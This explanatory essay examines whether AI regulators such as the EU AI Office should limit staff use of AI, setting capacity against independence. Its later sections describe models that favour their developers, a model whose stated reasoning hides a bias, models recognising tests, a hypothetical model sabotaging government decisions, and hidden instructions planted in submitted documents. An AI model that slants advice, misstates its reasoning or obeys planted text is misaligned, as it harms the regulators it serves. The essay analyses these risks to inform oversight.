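# Restricting AI regulators' own use of AI: independence against capacity

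## What is the dispute about AI regulators using AI?

AI regulators are public bodies with legal power over AI developers. Their staff can now use AI in their own work, but the most capable tools come largely from the companies they oversee. The AI Office, for example, is the part of the European Commission that has enforced the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2026. An official there might receive a developer's safety report on a new model and have to judge whether the company's case for releasing the model is sound. The official could read the whole report or ask a chatbot to summarize it, and the chatbot may run on a model from the company that wrote the report.

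Such reports already reach the Office. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories give the Office a "Model Report" by the time they place a model on the market, redacting only what national security laws require. The report contains the company's argument that the model's risks are acceptable, an account of its safety measures and their limits, and any available reports from outside evaluators. Reading it takes judgment. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that a developer has decided what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that no rule requires it to disclose these as decisions. A summary that gave the company's conclusions but left out those choices would look complete, even though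 the official would be missing the part most worth questioning.

In *Commission launches a new general-purpose AI tool* (2024), the European Commission announced GPT@EC, an internal service that gives staff a choice of language models for drafting, summarising and coding. The EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection authority for its own institutions, lets its staff use GPT@EC in all their activities, including supervision, enforcement and investigations. The models include OpenAI's and Mistral's, and both companies have signed the Code. The EDPS supervises EU institutions, not developers, so the conflict is slightly less direct. But it enforces the AI Act for AI systems that EU institutions use, and Collins (2026), in *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’*, reported that the European Parliament was about to introduce a platform with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. An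 EDPS official could therefore end up examining an OpenAI-based system with the help of an OpenAI model.

This dispute concerns the answers AI gives officials and whether officials should rely on them. Confidentiality is a separate problem. According to the EDPS, the cloud providers behind GPT@EC store neither prompts nor answers, and their contracts bar them from viewing either.

### The work of a regulator, and where AI could help

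Summarising a safety report is one part of a regulator's work, which ranges from writing rules to punishing companies that break them. The AI Office is a convenient example because it does nearly all of this work. A testing institute without legal power over developers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, does only part of it and is an evaluator rather than a regulator.

Regulatory work starts with drafting. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists codes of practice, guidelines and supporting legislation among the Office's products. An AI tool could compare a draft guideline with existing law and mark the contradictions. The European Commission's (2024) internal AI plan similarly gives better policy design as one aim of equipping staff with AI. A model could then group consultation replies by argument so that staff see which objections recur. Without a machine summary,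 staff would not always read the replies carefully. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel warns that regulators under time pressure may fail to tell good submissions from bad ones, or may ignore most of them.

Once rules are in force, companies send documents to the regulator. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies to information requests sent in late August about their safety and security measures. AI could extract each company's answer to the same question and set the answers side by side. The Office can also test a model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can appoint independent experts to do so and request access to the model, including its source code. AI could write test code for this work, or grade thousands of answers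 that no team would have time to read.

Incident reports have short deadlines. Signatories of the European Commission's Code have two days to send an initial report when their model has contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Office also receives complaints from the public and tips from whistleblowers, through tools described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A model could merge duplicates and put urgent cases first, but it might have to rank reports about itself. CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about hacking incidents involving their own models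 before the incidents became public, so an official using one of Anthropic's Claude models to rank incoming reports that week would have had it rank a report about Claude.

The most developed proposals for using AI in investigations come from finance. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes AI agents, hosted by the regulator, that would search anonymised data from many firms for risks and crimes that span several of them. An AI regulator could search developers' logs in the same way.

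The last task, and the one with the highest stakes, is deciding on penalties. A model could find comparable past cases and draft the reasoning. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company like Alphabet, the upper limit would exceed 9 billion euros. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

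### Capacity and independence

Capacity is the amount of competent regulatory work a body can complete in a given time, so unreliable summaries do not add to it. The AI Office has a little over 125 staff for all its tasks, including promoting AI in Europe.

Independence is a regulator's ability to reach judgments that neither the regulated companies nor their AI systems have steered. Companies steered regulators long before AI. Von Knebel distinguishes capture through money and jobs, through status and personal loyalty, and through information, where officials decide on the basis of data the industry chose to supply. A regulator's use of a company's model could become another channel for capture through information.

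An AI system can also steer a regulator's judgment when no company intends it to. FinTech Global's *Regulators’ AI tools face the accountability test* gives the example of a supervisory model trained on past enforcement files, which would focus on areas regulators had already examined and miss problems forming elsewhere. A model built entirely in-house could have the same problem. Independence from companies and independence from AI systems therefore need separate protection, because a rule that secures one may do little for the other.

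People also often call a regulator independent when politicians cannot dictate its findings. The AI Office has little independence of this kind, because it sits inside the Commission, a political body that also imposes the fines. Rules on staff use of AI would not change this, and the dispute is about the first two kinds of independence.

Greater capacity can also help a regulator stay independent. Von Knebel argues that understaffed regulators rely more on the companies they regulate for information and expertise, so a shortage of capacity is a cause of capture. A rule that protects officials from a biased AI tool might leave them with so little time that they accept a company's account of its model.

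### From disclosure to a full ban

An AI-use restriction is a rule that bans, limits or attaches conditions to AI use by a regulator's staff. The five main kinds differ considerably in how much they would change for the official with the safety report.

| Restriction | What the official may do with the safety report |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Use any model, and record that use in the file |
| Human review | Use any model, and check its output before relying on it |
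| Company separation | Use a model, but not one from the company that wrote the report |
| Reserved task | Use AI for other work, but judge the company's safety case without it |
| Full ban | Use no AI for any part of the job |

Rules like the first two already exist. European Parliament staff must label material produced with AI, according to Collins, and EDPS staff must review GPT@EC's output before using it for work. The EDPS also prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on individuals. This is stricter than requiring review but less strict than reserving a task, since an official may still consult the model before deciding. The Commission also has staff guidelines on generative AI, and a member of the public obtained the July 2025 revision through a request for access to documents.

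The order of severity holds for a single report from a single company, but it can fail for work that concerns the whole industry. When an official compares replies from 30 companies, or drafts a guideline that will bind all of them, company separation excludes the models of every frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models). For those tasks, it is close to a ban unless the regulator has a good model from another source.

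### The two positions

Supporters of strict limits hold that AI should not help to write or apply the rules that govern it. A regulator is useful because it can test a company's claims without depending on the company, and officials who use the company's model to read, sort and draft become dependent on it again. Unlike a lobbyist's argument, a slant in a model's summary has no visible author. Officials cannot inspect the model to rule out a slant, and if the whole office uses the same model, the same slant enters every file. Futurium's *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a community post on a platform that the Commission hosts, calls the arrangement regulatory capture and compares it with credit ratings before 2008, when the companies being assessed paid for the ratings and supplied much of the information behind them. Supporters also argue that officials who stop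 reading safety reports will in time lose the ability to notice when a summary is wrong, a loss that no accuracy test would reveal. A draft report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, ACUS (2024), urges agencies to ask what they may be giving up as they come to rely on AI in enforcement, including the expertise and human character that justify their place in the constitutional system.

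Supporters of AI use reply that a regulator that works by hand will fall behind developers that automate. Companies can produce models, documents and incidents faster than a public body can hire people to review them, and safety reports don't protect anyone if nobody reads them. The caseload may also grow sharply. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under the strictest obligations, but in their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. Some of the work may be impossible for human staff, however many are hired. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that oversight of autonomous systems must happen in real time and that supervisory AI will almost certainly carry it out.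 On this view, a strict rule would protect independence in the few cases that officials reach but leave the rest unexamined. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, extends the worry about falling behind to government as a whole.

Neither side has much direct evidence about AI regulators. The credit-rating comparison fits only in part, because a regulator chooses its own AI supplier, whereas the rated companies chose and paid their raters. On the other side, FinTech Global, relaying a post by a vendor of compliance software, argues that bank examiners cannot read a million automated lending decisions. That is true, but an AI regulator with 30 replies to review has far less to read.

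### What evidence could settle

Part of the dispute is about principle. Someone who thinks that a regulated company's product should not be used in public judgments about that company will not change their mind because of a productivity study. Von Knebel adds the practical point that even without capture, the appearance of privileged influence can damage a regulator's legitimacy. The rest of the dispute is empirical and concerns how much AI speeds up the work, how much it distorts the work, and where the distortion occurs.

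The relevant measure of speed is the net speed-up, which is the time a case takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, including the time spent checking. If a report takes 20 hours to assess by hand, and 5 hours with a summary plus another 5 to check the summary against the original, the net speed-up is 2. It would be 4 if the checking were left out. Officials' impressions are a poor guide to this number. In a study of the Commission's earlier in-house tool, GPT@JRC, Fernandez Machado, Amaral-Garcia and Duch Brown found that users reported productivity gains, but those users may not have counted the time they spent checking.

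Distortion is the share of a review's protective value lost because an AI tool misled the reviewer, whether by error or by design. Its distribution across companies matters as well as its average. Suppose a tool makes reviewers overlook one serious defect in ten. If the misses are spread evenly, the regulator still has a nine-in-ten chance of finding any given defect at every company. But if one company supplies the tool and accounts for a tenth of all defects, and every miss is in its own reports, the regulator finds none of that company's defects, even though the average is the same. Company separation would address the second pattern but not the first.

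The stage of the work at which regulators use AI also matters. Colleagues review a draft guideline and the public is consulted on it, so somebody may object to a misleading sentence. But if a tool wrongly ranks an incident report last, staff may never review it.

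## How short of staff are AI regulators, and how much could AI help?

The AI Office had about 145 staff when its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Roughly a quarter of them work on the safety of the most capable models, which the AI Act calls models with systemic risk. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who gave this total and counted 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The European Commission's page about the Office gives an older figure of 125.

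Other counts of the safety team differ by a few people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, put the number at over 40 in a parliamentary answer cited in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. She said that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for active enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. That figure seems to leave out one of the two teams, since lawyers who check compliance also do enforcement work. The two teams together have about 72 people.

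Critics of the Office's staffing often call for 160 people. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news brief, reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to reach that number by 2030. Christoph describes a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 by the same year. Pour Demain's number covers only the supervision of general-purpose models, so it would more than quadruple the 36-person team rather than slightly enlarge the Office's staff of 145.

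New posts may close part of the gap. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the Office was expanding by 38 people, but according to Soares, those posts were only a proposal and depended on the EU's 2027 budget. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a plan to add 53 staff, though some would run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under supervision.

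### What the staff have to do

The Office supervises the developers of frontier models. The European Commission explains that the Office also enforces the transparency rules and the bans on harmful practices for AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and for systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office and national authorities, and the Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. These experts add expertise but can't replace full-time case handlers. Christoph notes that even fewer outside evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

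Most of the Office's contact with developers begins informally. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its first tool of choice. In these talks, which began in 2025, staff ask a developer how it assesses and reduces risks. If the talks are not enough, the Office can demand information, request access to a model for testing, require the developer to reduce a risk, and finally fine the developer or restrict the model.

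The Office used the first of these formal powers in late August 2026. Mondaq dates the information requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date seems more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers and 29 August was a Saturday. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), Virkkunen posted about enforcement on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the later date.

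Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. It asked for those summaries and for an account of how the companies comply with EU copyright law. A Commission spokesman cited by MLex gave a single figure of more than 30 companies for both subjects, so it is unclear how many had to answer safety questions. The Commission did not name any of the companies at first. In October, Virkkunen told dpa (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients.

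Thirty replies are not many for an office of 145, but the safety team has 38 members. If they divided the 30 companies evenly, each company would get little more than one person, who would also have to prepare dialogues, read incident reports and arrange model tests. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter expect hundreds of models to pass the Act's computing threshold. With 200 models, each member of the team would be responsible for about five.

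Serious incidents can also interrupt planned work. In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later, AP reported that Anthropic's models had hacked into three organisations during testing. A small team must decide whether to investigate such cases immediately and, if so, which other work to postpone.

Touzet would concentrate the Office's staff on the few companies that build the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, warns against spending all enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control, because the Commission should not choose which risks to examine based on headlines. Both concerns are reasonable, and a larger team would have less need to choose between them. AI Founders expects the present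 team to enforce selectively and to depend on complaints.

British regulators describe a similar problem. At least 13 of them have responsibilities involving AI, but none is dedicated to it. Those that appeared before a parliamentary committee in February 2026 had no power to approve AI products before release. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, the chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission called resources the greatest hurdle. Her organisation's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she said amounted to a 35 percent cut. The regulators told the committee that the law was largely adequate to deal with discrimination by AI, but that they lacked the capacity to enforce it proactively.

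### Why hiring is slow

Regulators can struggle to fill new posts as well as to fund them. Dagens PS attributes the AI Office's slow recruitment largely to the EU's rigid pay scales, which compete poorly with private salaries in AI. The Office also competes with other public bodies for staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written soon after the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, found that at least two of the Office's staff had moved to the UK's AI Security Institute that year.

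The Institute is only an evaluator and has no enforcement powers, but it started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that it could act like "great startups within government" because it avoided much of the usual bureaucracy. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office, which needs lawyers and formal procedures because companies can challenge its decisions. Still, the two bodies need many of the same technical specialists.

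Slow hiring strengthens the case for AI tools, since the Office can give them to existing staff without waiting for the next budget. How much this helps depends on how many hours the tools save after subtracting the time officials spend checking the results.

### How much time AI saves on a case

Suppose a case takes 90 hours by hand. An official spends 45 hours reading the company's documents and 45 hours on everything else, such as questioning the company, discussing the evidence with colleagues and writing a decision. If AI summarises the documents, the reading takes 9 hours, but checking the summaries takes another 6. The case now takes 45 + 9 + 6 = 60 hours, a net speed-up of 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, so the official can finish fifteen cases in the time that ten used to take.

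The same calculation works for a case of any length. The time with AI, as a share of the time without it, is

(1 − p) + p/s + r

where p is the share of the work that AI can do, s is how many times faster that share becomes, and r is the checking time as a share of the original total. In the example, p is 0.5, s is 5 and r is 6/90, or about 0.07. The sum is about 0.67, and dividing 1 by it gives the net speed-up of 1.5.

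Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters most:

| Version of the 90-hour case | Work without AI | Work with AI | Checking | Total hours | Net speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 45 | 9 | 6 | 60 | 1.5 |
| AI works twice as fast | 45 | 4.5 | 6 | 55.5 | 1.6 |
| AI is instant and needs no checking | 45 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 2.0 |
| AI can do 70 percent of the work | 27 | 12.6 | 6 | 45.6 | 2.0 |
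| Checking takes 36 hours | 45 | 9 | 36 | 90 | 1.0 |
| The official rereads everything | 45 | 9 | 45 | 99 | 0.9 |

Doubling the model's speed saves only 4.5 hours, because the reading already takes far less time than the rest of the case. Even an instant, perfect model could not raise the net speed-up above 2 while half the work stays manual. In general, the limit is 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the work the model does.

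Checking can cancel the time saved. AI saves time only if r is smaller than p(1 − 1/s), which is 36 hours in this case. An official who rereads every document to verify the summary spends 99 hours on the case, 9 more than without AI. The extra time may still be worthwhile if the summary draws attention to something the official would have missed, but the benefit is then quality rather than speed. Because a quick look and a complete rereading both count as human review, but only the quick look saves time, any rule that requires staff to review AI output needs to specify how thorough the review must be.

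The biggest practical gain in the table comes from giving AI a larger share of the work. But much of the work beyond reading and sorting is judgment, such as deciding whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion. AI's judgments also take longer to check. An official can compare a quotation with the original in a minute, but may have to work through the whole safety case to check the model's assessment of it. The table leaves checking time at 6 hours when AI does 70 percent of the work, which is probably too optimistic.

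Some tasks offer much larger gains. If the Office tests a model with 5,000 questions and grading an answer by hand takes two minutes, staff would need about 167 hours. If AI grades the answers in an hour and an official regrades a random sample of 250, the work takes a little over 9 hours, which is about 18 times faster. Sampling keeps the checking short here because the answers are separate and a person can verify each grade. It is less suited to a safety report, whose most important weakness may be in a single paragraph that a sample would miss. Even in grading, random sampling could miss a rare but serious error.

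AI also becomes more useful as documents get longer. If the company in the 90-hour case submitted twice as much material, an official working without AI would need 135 hours. With AI, and with twice as much checking, the case would take 45 + 18 + 12 = 75 hours, a net speed-up of 1.8 times. This supports the argument that regulators will fall behind if only companies automate. A developer that uses AI to write longer replies could, with little effort, add many hours to a regulator's reading.

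All these figures are illustrative. The real values of p, s and r will vary from task to task, and user surveys like the one on GPT@JRC are unlikely to reveal them. A better test would assign similar cases at random to officials with and without AI and record all the hours they spend until a supervisor accepts the work. It should also count time lost to mistakes that surface later, such as the extra correspondence when a wrong summary leads the Office to send a company a pointless question.

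### Steps that AI cannot shorten

Saving working hours does not shorten a case by the same proportion, because officials spend much of a case waiting. An information request must set a deadline for the company's reply, and the company may take until then to answer. If the Office then wants to test the model, it needs access from the developer and may have to appoint outside experts.

Cases that could end in a fine have further steps. The rules for these cases, described on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, took effect on 10 August 2026. They cover written observations on the Commission's preliminary findings, access to the file and the protection of confidential information. A company needs time to read the findings and prepare its defence, and a regulator that works faster has no right to shorten that time. Interviews with company staff,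 hearings and compliance dialogues also take as long as the people in them need.

Suppose that the 90-hour case also involves 12 weeks of waiting for the company. An official who works 36 hours a week would need 2.5 weeks for the work, so the case would last 14.5 weeks. With a net speed-up of 1.5, the work would take about 1.7 weeks and the case would last about 13.7. The official would save a third of the working time, but the case would end only about 6 percent sooner.

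Officials can use the hours saved to work on other cases while they wait, so AI would help the Office handle more cases at once, even if each case took almost as long as before. It would help least when a dangerous model is already on the market and the Office is waiting for evidence that only the developer has. Stronger rights of access could then save more time than a better summarising tool.

### Could AI replace the missing staff?

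If all the work of the 36-person team resembled the 90-hour case, a net speed-up of 1.5 times would let it do the work of 54 people. This is a substantial gain for a team that struggles to hire, but far below the 160 staff that Pour Demain recommends. If the team also got all 38 proposed posts, which is unlikely, its 74 members could do the work of 111 people.

To match 160 people without hiring anyone, the team would need a net speed-up of about 4.4. The AI in the example could not reach that even if it helped with every part of the case. With p at 1, s at 5 and checking still at 6 hours, a case would take 24 hours. The net speed-up would be 3.75, enough for the work of 135 people, and officials would spend all their time on cases operating the AI and checking its output.

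The comparison may understate how much AI could help, because the target of 160 people is for 2030 and today's workload may need fewer. But it also overstates AI's help by treating all of the team's time as casework, ignoring dialogues, hearings and training. With the 38 new posts, the Office would need the same AI to help with about three quarters of the work to reach the target. Reading accounts for only half of the example case, so the Office would then be using AI for much of the judgment as well.

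## How could an AI tool bias the regulator that uses it?

An official who asks a model to summarise a company's safety report cannot tell from the summary alone whether it is slanted towards the company. The official would need to compare it with the summary the same model would have written if the report had come from a different company, and nobody produces that second summary in ordinary work. Researchers can test for slant by putting the same question to a model many times, changing only a detail that should make no difference, such as the company's name, and comparing the answers. Several experiments of this kind in 2026 found slants, many of them small, in commercial models.

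An AI tool can give an official slanted answers for four reasons. Training can slant a model unintentionally, or the developer can slant it on purpose. A capable model could also have its own aims and pursue them through its advice. Finally, a company can hide text in its documents to steer whichever tool the regulator uses to read them. Company separation would help against only some of these.

### Slants that nobody intended

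A language model learns from text and then from ratings of its answers, and it picks up habits its developer did not choose. One of them is favoring text written by AI. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) paired human-written descriptions of 109 products from a shopping site and 100 scientific papers with descriptions by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Models were then asked which product to buy, or which paper to include in a literature review. GPT-4 chose the product with GPT-4's description 88 percent of the time. Research assistants who didn't know which text was which chose GPT-4's product descriptions only 28 percent of the time.

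The version published in 2025 added 250 film summaries and had five models judge each other's text as well as their own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, counted the results again. The models chose AI-written product descriptions 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did. Żatuchin also tested whether each model favoured its own text over that of the other four. The average difference was 1.9 points, which could easily be chance. The test would have detected a difference of 3.4 points about four times in five. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company, Rankfor.AI, but the data are public and the recount matches the published figures.

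Suppose an official asks an AI tool to compare a developer's account of an incident with a whistleblower's. The developer drafted its account with AI, and the whistleblower wrote without it. If the tool favors AI-written text, it might rate the developer's account as clearer and better supported, leading the official to close the file. Using a rival company's model wouldn't solve the problem if that model has the same bias.

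These results do not carry over directly to regulatory work. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so the results do not measure the bias of today's tools. The effect was also weaker for scientific abstracts, which resemble safety reports more than advertisements do. GPT-4 chose its own abstracts 77 percent of the time, but the research assistants also chose them 60 percent of the time, and Laurito and colleagues accept that GPT-4 may have written better abstracts.

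Xu, Li and Jiang found a stronger effect when models screened CVs. The models preferred CVs they had written themselves, with a measured bias of 67 to 82 percent for the major models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own CVs. This comparison cannot distinguish a preference for the model's own text from a preference for AI text in general, but it suggests that a company could gain by finding out which model a regulator uses.

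Models may also be too optimistic about AI as a field. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models to estimate salaries for 495 pairs of closely matched jobs, one in AI and one not. When the researchers swapped only the job titles, the AI title raised the estimate by about 10 percent. The AI jobs in the sample actually paid only 2.7 percent more. In a wider comparison of matched jobs, all 11 models overestimated AI salaries by more than other salaries.

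If the models showed the same bias on policy questions, they would overestimate the AI business that a rule might prevent. The rule would then look less worthwhile than it is to an official who asked about its cost. This is only a possibility, because Trabelsi and colleagues did not test policy questions. But every model they tested leaned the same way, so changing supplier would be unlikely to help.

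A model's values can bend its numbers too. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked recent models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend: if the estimate came out above a certain threshold, the money would go to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. In half of the trials the researchers reversed the rule. They measured bias as

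2 × (p − 0.5)

where p is the share of estimates that landed on the side that helped the good cause. A model that ignored the bet would score 0. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, so around 90 percent of their estimates landed on the good side. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58 percent.

Claude models often adjusted their assumptions until the estimate crossed the threshold, while stating in their visible reasoning that they were ignoring the bet. An official who read that reasoning to check the answer would trust a biased number more. A regulator's questions rarely involve a bet, but they do have moral stakes. For example, an estimate of how many people a model's failure could harm bears on whether the model stays on the market.

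### Slants that a developer adds

A developer can steer a model through training or through the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, cite a public example. The head of engineering at xAI, which Elon Musk runs, said that a change to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, targeted sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An official who used Grok at the time to research misinformation on Musk's social network could have received a seemingly complete answer that left out the most relevant criticism.

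Finke and Casper also ran the broadest test so far of whether models protect their developers. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models about them, using 25 prompts. In some prompts they asked whether a story was accurate or how it reflected on the company, and in one they asked whether the company should face more regulation. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was. The researchers registered their method before running the experiment.

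The result, called partiality, is the extra favour that a company's models show towards that company, after allowing for how favourable the models are in general and how bad each story is. It is 0 when there is no extra favour, and would be 1 if the models were entirely favourable about their own company and entirely unfavourable about all the others.

| Company | Partiality | 95 percent confidence interval |
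|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

OpenAI and Mistral are both suppliers to the Commission's GPT@EC. Finke and Casper could distinguish partiality from zero for four companies, and OpenAI's was the smallest. They left out Mistral because it had too little news coverage, so the Commission cannot assume that Mistral's models are neutral.

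A single answer reveals little about whether an AI tool is biased. The researchers showed DeepSeek V4 Pro a report that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of harvesting its data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model answered that it was not, noting that the accusation was unproven and came from a competitor. An official could hold that view for good reasons, and so would have no cause to suspect the tool. The slant appears only in the average of many answers, but it could still lead an official to leave a complaint unexamined.

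These results do not show that any company wanted its models to be partial. Finke and Casper consider three explanations: developers trained the models to protect the company, the partiality is a side effect of other choices, or the models developed the tendency on their own. They note that Anthropic, in its published principles, asks Claude to be even-handed but also to be careful about causing Anthropic legal or reputational harm. A model could learn partiality from the second instruction even if Anthropic only meant to prevent scandals. Training text written by a company's own staff could have a similar effect.

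The newest models were the least partial at all four companies. This may be a real improvement, but Finke and Casper warn that newer models may also be better at recognising a test. In at least 23 samples, two Claude models wrote that the user might be checking whether the model would believe invented stories about Anthropic.

Betley and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. In one test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less favourable when the company was Google. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude first, so the comparison may be unfair to Anthropic. Still, a fluke is unlikely, because two experiments with little in common both found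 that Claude favours its developer.

For the regulator, the main difference between a deliberate slant and an accidental one is that the deliberate one is harder to find. An accidental slant will probably appear across many subjects, where researchers can measure it. A developer that wanted to influence regulators could limit the slant to a few questions that only regulators ask, which would barely change a broad average like Finke and Casper's. No public evidence shows that a developer has done this. Company separation would protect against it in cases about that developer.

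### A model's own aims

A model may describe its developer too favorably without pursuing any goal. The more serious possibility is that a model with its own goals uses its position as an adviser to advance them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) examines this possibility under the name "decision sabotage within major governments", in which a model that can shape much of the information reaching important decision-makers uses that influence to steer government action toward its own interests.

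Anthropic believes governments account for most of the remaining sabotage risk outside frontier developers. But it thinks a model could influence a major decision only by making consistent choices across many conversations without becoming obvious. Its main reason for confidence is that its tests found no hidden and consistent goals in Claude Opus 4.6, the model the analysis focuses on. It calls this a strong mitigating factor. It gives moderate weight to governments' caution in adopting new technology, and little weight to monitoring, because it sees less of what its models do for outside customers. It rates the overall risk of sabotage, in governments and elsewhere, as "very low but not negligible".

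That rating depends on several assumptions. Anthropic assumes, among other things, that no major government relies on Claude so heavily that the model could strongly influence high-stakes decisions. The assessment would be in doubt if there were credible evidence that a government relied on any language model in this way and also used Claude. The low rating therefore applies to governments that use AI lightly, and a regulator that cited it as a reason to use AI heavily would undermine one of the rating's assumptions.

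A few dozen people at an AI regulator may prepare many of the decisions that matter most to AI developers. If they all used one AI tool to read reports and draft findings, it could greatly influence AI policy even if it did only a tiny share of the government's work.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed a version of Anthropic's analysis that covered the same model and risks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the overall rating and "mostly" agreed that the government pathway added little risk. But METR found a significant weakness in the reasoning, which relies on Anthropic's tests of the model's goals. METR did not consider those tests sensitive enough, partly because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without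 a major incident.

The review was not fully independent, because Anthropic could veto its publication. METR reports that the only change it made at Anthropic's request was to reword one minor point. METR's access also helped its review, since Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions and showed it the passages that the public version leaves out.

The February rating is also becoming outdated. Under Anthropic's criteria, a model whose reasoning had improved by the equivalent of three months of early-2025 progress could put the analysis in doubt. In April, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and in August it published another full risk report. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called some of the August disclosures alarming but found the report moderately reassuring overall. To know the risk from its own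 tool, a regulator needs an assessment of the model it uses and how it uses it.

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which a model's own aims changed a regulator's decision. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because an official who received a subtly distorted summary would have no reason to report it. But to influence decisions this way, a model would need a lasting goal, enough understanding of the agency to know which facts to change, and the ability to change them repeatedly without being caught. The slants found in experiments require much less of a model. For now, those measured slants are a stronger argument for restrictions.

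### Text hidden in a submission

A company can also try to influence a regulator's tool that it did not build. A language model processes its user's instructions and the document as one continuous text, and it cannot always distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. If a safety report contains a sentence telling AI readers to describe the safeguards as adequate, the model may do so. The company could hide that sentence from people, for example by printing it in white on a white page. The official would see an ordinary report and a favourable summary, and might decide that there is no need to ask further questions.

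*'Positive review only'* (Nikkei Asia, 2025) found hidden instructions to AI tools in 17 scientific preprints from 14 institutions. Most of the instructions asked for a good review, and the researchers who hid them were counting on some reviewers to have a model read the paper for them. A developer submitting documents to a regulator faces the same temptation with much more money at stake, although it also has more to lose, because the hidden text stays in the file as evidence. A slant in the regulator's AI model itself would not leave that kind of evidence.

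Using a model from a different company does not protect the regulator from instructions hidden in a document that a company submits, because they can mislead a rival's model or one that the regulator built itself. The best protection is to extract the visible text before the model sees the document, but the company can still influence the model with sentences that anyone can read.

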